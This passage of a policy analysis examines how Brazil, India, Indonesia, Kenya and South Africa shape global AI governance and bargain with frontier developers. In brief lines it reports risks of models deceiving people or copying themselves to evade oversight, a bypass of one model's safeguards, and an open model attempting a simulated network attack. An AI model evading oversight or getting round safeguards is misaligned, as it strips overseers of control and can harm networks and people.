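- the G20's AI principles
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the Seoul ministerial statement

None of the five states can be among the 118, because four belong to the G20 and Kenya took part in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. South Africa seems to be outside the 118 only because of its G20 membership.

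The count measures formal participation, so a country that helped write a text scores the same as one that only accepted it. It also leaves out UN agreements, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which would have brought the number of absent countries close to zero. Bhutan, Fiji and Guyana endorsed the declaration of the 2026 summit in New Delhi. If UNCTAD added that text as an eighth initiative, the number of absent countries would fall, but those three governments would have no more control over frontier developers.

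UNCTAD's argument about what the rules leave out is stronger, because many countries in the Global South supply AI companies with minerals and content moderation, and rules written without these countries may ignore the conditions of that work. Kenya has a seat in several of these forums, but content moderators in Nairobi have still had to rely on Kenyan courts.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

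The British government invited 27 other countries and the European Union to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They said much less about development, though they welcomed policies that could help poorer countries build AI capacity.

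At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a plan for their safety institutes to cooperate. None of the five states signed either. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia and Kenya, issued a longer statement with the EU. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all the texts.

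The ministers discussed frontier risk in more detail than those at any other summit. They named models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. In the same statement, they recognised the need for more joint research with developing countries and for safety tests that reflect different languages and cultures.

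The signatories of the Paris statement of February 2025 made access to AI their first priority. They commended the earlier safety work and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency, but the statement contains no thresholds. All five states appear on the list of 58 signatory countries published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit with the French president. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* says discussion of AI's risks was sidelined. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said it wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security.

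Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, along with China and Russia. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the text with the final list of endorsers, which includes 90 countries and two international organisations. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". It comes closest to these topics in a paragraph on security, which recognises the importance of voluntary measures led by industry.

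| Text | Brazil | India | Indonesia | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

As the summits' contents changed, their names moved from "safety" to "action" and then "impact". Mahapatra (2026) points out in *India AI Impact Summit* that this signalled a change in what governments and companies wanted. India also wanted as many countries as possible to sign its declaration, which gave it little reason to insist on difficult clauses. *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had more than 70 signatories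 by 20 February and was hoping for 80, and that the declaration was still unpublished a day after it was expected.

Adhana (2026) reports in *Global South cooperation takes centre stage at India AI impact summit 2026* that Indonesia's representative, like those of Uganda and Ghana, stressed shared learning, compatible regulation and infrastructure partnerships. The declaration includes a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge and a guide to resilient infrastructure, but nothing on making national regulations compatible.

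African governments were less visible. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, counted two African heads of state and ministers from four African countries, one of them Kenya. She reported 11 African endorsements, and the final list has 12. She suspects that the organisers consulted African governments too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities. Either could explain why South Africa is not on the list, but its ministry may also have been short of time.

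Frontier developers made separate, voluntary commitments in New Delhi. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), they promised better evidence on how people use AI in practice and stronger tests in different languages. The second promise is useful to the five states, whose citizens speak many languages that developers rarely test, but it does not replace the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

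### The network of AI safety institutes

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists them as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, and sent its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo.

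Members of the network coordinate research, testing and guidance, according to the mission statement in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED). They can share results and agree on how to run a test, but membership gives them no right to inspect a model before its release. A developer that lets the British institute test a new model does not have to let Kenya do the same.

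Diplomacy evidently mattered as well as technical capacity in deciding who joined the network. Kenya got a seat without a large institute at home, and its 2025 strategy was still proposing to create one. India, which announced a safety institute two months after the San Francisco meeting, is not a member, nor are Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul plan behind the network.

In 2025 the network published a joint test of two openly available models in ten languages, including Swahili. Kenya's membership may have influenced the choice of Swahili, but the test also covered Telugu and Farsi, which are mainly spoken in countries outside the network, so Swahili might have been included anyway.

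In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, describe the change as a "re-focus" of the network's priorities. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when it completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya can use that guidance for free, though it still needs specialists who can apply it.

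### The United Nations

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so the five states have their most equal voice there. In 2024 the Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel on AI, a policy dialogue among governments, and a network of centres to share expertise, computing and data. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

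The United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Each of the five states therefore either voted in favour or did not vote.

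South Africa is among the countries with an expert on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so the South African member does not speak for the country's government. This independence makes the panel's findings more credible and limits what any state can gain from having a national on it.

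The panel wrote its first report in three months and presented it at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026. Participants called for an inclusive system of global governance and for practical measures instead of abstract ethics, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres asked that any future agreement put safety first, particularly children's safety.

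The Advisory Body had wanted governments to meet twice a year, but *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that the second Dialogue will not take place until May 2027, in New York. The article also describes a presentation by Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Song said that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards, and he recommended open-source AI as a way for them to meet local needs. African researchers' findings about their own dependence on foreign testers agree with his assessment. Wider use of open-source AI would also suit Chinese developers, who produce the best open models.

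In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on rights and development. The Dialogue gave them an audience but cannot adopt binding rules. The United States, home to the three leading developers, also objects to the panel that supplies the Dialogue's evidence.

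### The G20 and BRICS

Four of the five states chaired the G20 one after another: Indonesia in 2022, India in 2023, Brazil in 2024 and South Africa in 2025. The chair sets the agenda and usually writes the first draft of the final declaration, so these governments had unusually strong influence for four years.

South Africa used its G20 presidency to set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. It wanted the G20 to support AI in Africa, and the leaders' declaration, adopted in Johannesburg in November 2025, backed a voluntary initiative to do so. The United Arab Emirates, a guest at the summit, announced $1 billion for AI projects on the continent. The pledge fits South Africa's request, but the Emirates made it independently and would decide how to spend the money.

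The United States boycotted the Johannesburg G20 summit. It took over the presidency the following month and left South Africa out of its first preparatory meeting. A chair's influence can disappear quickly because the next chair can drop the subject.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, admitted Indonesia in January 2025. At the group's summit in Rio de Janeiro that July, its leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance. They called for global rules centred on the United Nations, fair access to the technology and respect for each country's digital sovereignty. They also asked for protection against unauthorised use of data by AI and for ways to pay the data's owners fairly.

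The request for payment is one of the better signs of influence in these texts, because Brazil was the host and its Senate had passed a bill with similar copyright rules seven months earlier. Drafts of the statement could confirm that the bill influenced it. The statement still left each government to write its own law, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has yet to vote on the bill.

### Chinese and American alternatives

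In July 2025 the Trump administration created a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that other countries could join, probably based in Shanghai. The two countries have since moved further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

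A second American project, Pax Silica, brings together friendly countries to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. India has made the clearest choice of the five states. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and has an AI partnership with the United States, but it remains in BRICS with China. The Singapore research institute ISAS (2026) places India in several overlapping networks, some aligned with Washington and others built around cooperation among developing countries.

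None of the other four was among Pax Silica's early signatories. Brazil and South Africa had reason to look for alternatives because the Trump administration imposed high tariffs on both in 2025. Indonesia joined BRICS that year and also negotiated a trade deal with Washington. Kenya belongs to neither BRICS nor Pax Silica and has mostly worked with Western governments on AI.

Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa supported the BRICS statement, but they would not necessarily back China's organisation. The BRICS leaders had asked for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance less than three weeks before Li's proposal. A separate body in Shanghai could support the UN's work, as China says it would, or compete with the UN for ministers' time.

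### India's proposal on computing power

India's effort to widen access to computing power shows how much of a proposal can be lost before any money is paid. India already had a working domestic version in the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised chips. It also hosted the New Delhi summit and made "democratizing AI resources" one of the summit's seven themes.

In the final declaration, the signatories recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources for all countries. They also agreed to "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they described as voluntary and non-binding. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without necessarily supporting it. Endorsing the declaration therefore does not oblige a government to share computing resources with other countries.

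The declaration names no fund, contributor or amount. Guterres had asked at the summit for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, but the signatories do not mention it. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), by the South African think tank Research ICT Africa, criticises the declaration for doing little to close gaps in infrastructure, computing and capital.

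Research ICT Africa also reports that the summit attracted $250 billion for infrastructure and local research, but ISAS cautions that the investment figures were non-binding pledges. A new commercial data centre in India might create jobs there, but a university in Nairobi would still have to pay the market price to use it.

France did better on money. The signatories in Paris announced a platform for "public interest" AI, whose work would include computing, data and training. According to Research ICT Africa, $400 million went towards the platform, about a third of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. At roughly $30,000 per advanced chip, the whole sum would buy about 13,000, compared with the 38,000 available through India's mission in February 2026. The platform also has to pay for its other work, so it could not supply much computing to dozens of countries.

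In 2024, the UN Advisory Body already considered it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries struggled to obtain, and proposed a basic level of support for those with no other source. It wrote that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country, which can be right only if China does not count as one.

India therefore had a strong voice and some influence over the agenda and the text, but it did not persuade other governments to pay for shared computing. ISAS thinks India wanted to bring the Global South together, attract investment and shape norms on access without accepting binding global rules. If so, the weak wording was only a partial defeat, because a voluntary charter was close to what India's diplomats wanted.

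Kenya reached a smaller agreement with India and Italy to work together on AI for Africa, particularly on voice systems in African languages, according to the Italian Embassy in New Delhi (2026). This agreement is also non-binding, but it has three partners and a specific product, so it will be much easier to tell whether it produces results.

### Development and frontier risk

The turn towards development gave more countries a hearing. Ninety endorsed the New Delhi declaration, more than three times as many as took part at Bletchley, and South Africa first signed a summit text when the agenda came to include access and inequality. There is also a practical argument for it. A health minister with too few nurses has little reason to attend a meeting only about biological weapons, and any future safety agreement will need the cooperation of countries that use frontier models as well as those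 that build them.

Commitments on frontier risk weakened over the same period. Ministers went from planning thresholds for severe risk to noting that it was important to understand AI's "potential security aspects". Critics called the New Delhi text too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

But attention to development does not explain that decline very well. The Seoul ministers discussed deceptive AI and support for developing countries in the same document, and India, Indonesia and Kenya signed it. These governments had accepted the strongest text on frontier risk before the summits shifted their focus. The United States changed president a few weeks before Paris, and its new vice-president used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The institute network dropped "safety" from its name even though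 nine of its ten members are rich countries or the EU.

India is partly to blame, because it hosted the summit with the weakest text and preferred voluntary measures. But the United States might not have signed a stricter declaration, just as it did not sign the Paris statement. Its signature is valuable only if it leads an American developer or regulator to act, though, and the New Delhi declaration specifies no particular action for either to take.

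The five states have more to lose from vague promises than countries that host frontier developers do. Britain can ask its own institute to test a model, whereas Indonesia depends largely on what developers and foreign testers choose to disclose. In a statement in Seoul, governments agreed to work on thresholds and called for tests in more languages. At the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027, India, Indonesia and Kenya could propose that governments finish the work on thresholds and pay for the tests.

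## Bargaining power over frontier AI developers

Outside the international forums, a government can bargain directly with an AI developer by offering something the developer needs or threatening to withhold it. The strength of the threat depends on what each side would do without a deal. A country has little power over a developer that can easily get the same thing elsewhere. It has more if it can turn to another AI supplier.

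### Users and revenue

India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, more than any country except the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026). ORF America's *Global AI* reports that India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and neighbouring markets have the largest and fastest-growing user bases for frontier systems. It calls the resulting leverage "substantial but largely unrealised".

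Most of these users pay little or nothing. In 2025 OpenAI launched an Indian subscription at ₹399 a month (about $4.50), then offered it free for a year. If 5% of India's 100 million users paid that price, OpenAI would earn roughly $270 million a year. Developers can survive without that revenue. Anthropic, for example, raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. The users matter more as future customers, whom a rival could win if OpenAI had to leave India.

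A ban would also hurt the country that imposed it, because students and small firms would lose a tool they rely on. Governments can therefore threaten a short ban over a serious abuse, or a limit on one feature, more convincingly than permanent exclusion.

### Data, languages and labelling labour

Developers have already collected most of the public text on the internet, so a government can withhold only data that is not public, such as health records, court archives or recordings of rural speech. A company that wants a better Tamil voice assistant could pay Tamil speakers directly, including those abroad. It would have no substitute for official records, but could build most commercial products without them.

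Rules on where companies store data have worked better. In July 2021 India's central bank barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers because it had not stored payment data in the country, and lifted the ban eleven months later, after Mastercard complied. The central bank could wait because Indian banks could issue cards from Visa or the domestic network RuPay instead. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models gained an option to keep data in India. *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) attributes the move to growing demand from Indian organisations, so it looks more like an effort to win customers than a response to a threat.

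Data labelling gives countries much less bargaining power. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama in Nairobi, 10 million hours of work would cost $125 million. Doubling the rate would add another $125 million, or 0.2% of what Anthropic raised in May. Clients can also move the work to another country, as Meta did, or use AI systems to do some of the rating.

### Minerals, energy and sites

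None of the five states appears to have used minerals to bargain with an AI developer. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel and Brazil produces about 90% of its niobium, but AI chips need little of either. South Africa is the largest source of platinum and ruthenium, which are more relevant because manufacturers use them in hard disks, where data centres store a great deal of data. But an export ban would affect disk makers before any AI developer, and the disk makers could turn to stocks, recycled metal and other producers while South African miners lost their jobs.

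Land and electricity are becoming more valuable. American opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months, according to a 2026 survey cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Google plans to spend about $15 billion on a data-centre hub in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. A host has the most bargaining power after construction, when the company cannot move the building.

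So far, governments have mostly competed to attract such projects. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they served customers worldwide from Indian data centres. The government could have asked for computing time in return. Two per cent of the power at a one-gigawatt site would run roughly 10,000 advanced chips, about a quarter of the number in India's subsidised computing programme. But if India asked for too much, a developer could build in Malaysia or the Gulf instead.

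### Public procurement

Governments buy software for schools, hospitals and tax offices, and can set conditions for suppliers. For example, an education ministry could refuse to buy a tutoring system until the developer published safety tests in the languages pupils speak. This threat is quite credible when several companies want the contract, because the ministry can buy from one that agrees.

A ministry has less bargaining power when it has little money to spend. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* warns that a country with a small market and no local computing may have nobody to hold accountable, because each company in the supply chain can say the duty belongs to another. Donations can also reduce bargaining power, since a clinic that receives a model free cannot threaten to stop paying for it. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that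 offers grants, technical support and free model use for health and education in poorer countries.

### Market access and the Meta case

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. Brazil has exercised this kind of influence.

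In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil. At the end of August the authority lifted the order, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object and leave out the data of people under 18.

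The fine Meta faced in Brazil would have been little more than $3 million a year, so it probably mattered less than the legal risk in a country with about 100 million Facebook users. Meta had also paused similar training in Europe weeks earlier, so it already knew how to do what Brazil asked. The order changed how Meta treated Brazilian users but did not stop it from developing the models.

Indonesia used a stronger measure in January 2026, when it blocked the chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. It restored access about three weeks later, after X, the platform that hosts Grok, described new safeguards. British and European regulators were also pressing X, so Indonesia can claim only part of the credit for those safeguards.

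In both cases the government objected to a specific harm to its own citizens and asked for a change the company could make quickly. A demand that a developer delay a dangerous model worldwide would cost the company far more, and Washington might retaliate. In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its rules for digital companies. India had dropped its 6% tax on online advertising that April while negotiating a trade deal with Washington.

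The same pressure could defeat a "token tax", a charge on the use of AI models. *Position* (2026) argues that usage-based taxes could benefit countries that have to rent computing from abroad. The revenue could pay for local testing, but the tax would give a developer no reason to make a model safer unless safer models were taxed less.

### The 2023 argument about catastrophic risk

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued early on, in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could help prevent AI from seriously harming human wellbeing worldwide. They were mainly concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at advanced tasks, make plans and pursue goals that conflict with human values. They identified four ways these countries could exert influence.

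| Route | What governments could do | Events since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training sites | Make companies report large training runs; inspect data centres | Frontier training has stayed mostly in the United States and China |
| Labelling labour | Raise wages and taxes to make advanced AI more expensive to build | Clients have moved work, and AI now does some of the rating |
| Open models | Require risk assessments from developers who adapt them | Open models have become far more capable |
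| International rules | Negotiate as a bloc | Summit texts on frontier risk have become weaker |

The first route depended on data centres in poorer countries being large enough for frontier training. In 2023 Abungu and colleagues cited an estimate that 10 megawatts was enough. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now uses close to a gigawatt. Sites planned in India could eventually reach that size, so this route may still open later.

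A more basic problem with the labour proposal is that it could weaken models' safeguards. Developers use human ratings partly to make models refuse harmful requests. If Kenya made the ratings more expensive, a developer might buy fewer and release the model anyway. Abungu and colleagues assume that companies would not want to release badly misaligned models, and concede that the richest companies could absorb the higher cost.

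Their concern about open models has held up best. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times in ten for the strongest closed models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A programmer in Bengaluru or Nairobi can now adapt such a model, so local law matters even where nobody trains a frontier system. None of the five states has a binding rule requiring a risk assessment before someone adapts one.

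Abungu and colleagues warned that governments might come to see highly capable AI as essential to development, a view close to the fourth industrial revolution framing. Those governments could then support weaker international rules, enforce privacy law less strictly and tolerate poor labour protection to keep data work cheap.

Some later events fit the warning, including the weak New Delhi declaration and Kenya's outsourcing bill. But the narrative alone does not explain weak rules, because India, Indonesia and Kenya had accepted much stronger language in Seoul while pursuing development at home.

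### Computing power and the cloud

The five states depend on foreign companies more than those companies depend on them. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks chip shipments. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

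The world had AI computing power equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). India's programme of 38,000 chips would be about 0.2% of that, even if each were as powerful as an H100. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Most organisations rent computing from a cloud company instead of buying chips. Even where the data centre is local, the United States can order an American owner to stop the service.

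### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department reportedly acted because a way around the models' safeguards had exposed their ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July, on terms in which foreign customers had no formal say. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

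A few Indian organisations had gained access to an early version of Mythos only days before the order, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government responded by starting work on a plan for AI infrastructure under domestic control. The government also negotiated with Washington and Anthropic. Meanwhile, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, tested software with other models, which officials thought offered 60% to 70% of Mythos's capabilities (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026)).

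CERT-In finally gained access in November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. India's size may have helped, but neither side has said what it offered. The negotiations also show how dependence can discourage regulation, because a government has a reason not to impose costly obligations on a developer while it spends months asking for that developer's model.

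### Chinese models as an alternative

Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded and runs on its own computers. This gives the five states some bargaining power over American developers, because a ministry that can use Kimi K3 has less reason to accept a high price or poor terms. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that an American rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip sales to countries such as India and Indonesia, gave those countries a reason to favour open models, often Chinese ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, but the June 2026 order gave them another reason to do so.

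Running such a model requires a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. A ministry could afford enough servers for its own staff but might struggle to serve millions of citizens. China also has few chips to spare. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Beijing could also stop its companies from releasing future models openly, which would leave users with older versions.

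Open models are less useful for bargaining over safety. If a government threatens to switch to Kimi K3 unless an American company tests its model more thoroughly, it is threatening to use a system with weaker safeguards. It would then have to do the testing itself.

### Acting together

India is large enough to bargain alone, but Kenya, with fewer than 60 million people, has much more to gain from allies. Together the five states have about 2 billion people, roughly a quarter of the world's population.

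Abungu and colleagues point to a precedent in medicine. In June 2001 a group of African countries, joined by Brazil, India, Indonesia and others, asked the World Trade Organization to discuss how patent rules affected access to medicines. That November WTO members confirmed in the Doha declaration that governments could license other companies to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. In 2007 Brazil used this power for the HIV drug efavirenz. It rejected a 30% discount from the manufacturer, Merck, and imported Indian copies at less than a third of the original price.

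The campaign had an advantage that countries negotiating with AI developers lack. A drug patent describes the invention, and Indian factories could make the same drug. A closed AI model's parameters are secret, so a licence to copy it would be useless without the developer's help. Open models are the nearest equivalent to generic drugs, but they are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

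Joint buying would be easier to arrange than a treaty. Countries in the Americas have bought vaccines together through the Pan American Health Organization since the late 1970s, which gets small states lower prices than they could get alone. African health ministries could similarly agree on one contract for medical AI that includes tests in Swahili, Hausa and other widely spoken languages. But no contract could guarantee access, because Anthropic would have had to obey the June order whatever it had promised. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend negotiating access guarantees with the producing states, along with shared regional computing.

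Regional rules would need someone to enforce them. The African Union's AI strategy and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide on AI ethics are both voluntary. COMESA, an African trade bloc that includes Kenya, has a competition commission that can fine companies across its 21 member states, but South Africa is not a member. Governments in the same region also compete for investment. If Kenya and Rwanda both want to be Africa's AI hub, a developer can use an offer from one to get better terms from the other. To prevent this, the two governments would have to agree on common terms before either signed its own deal.
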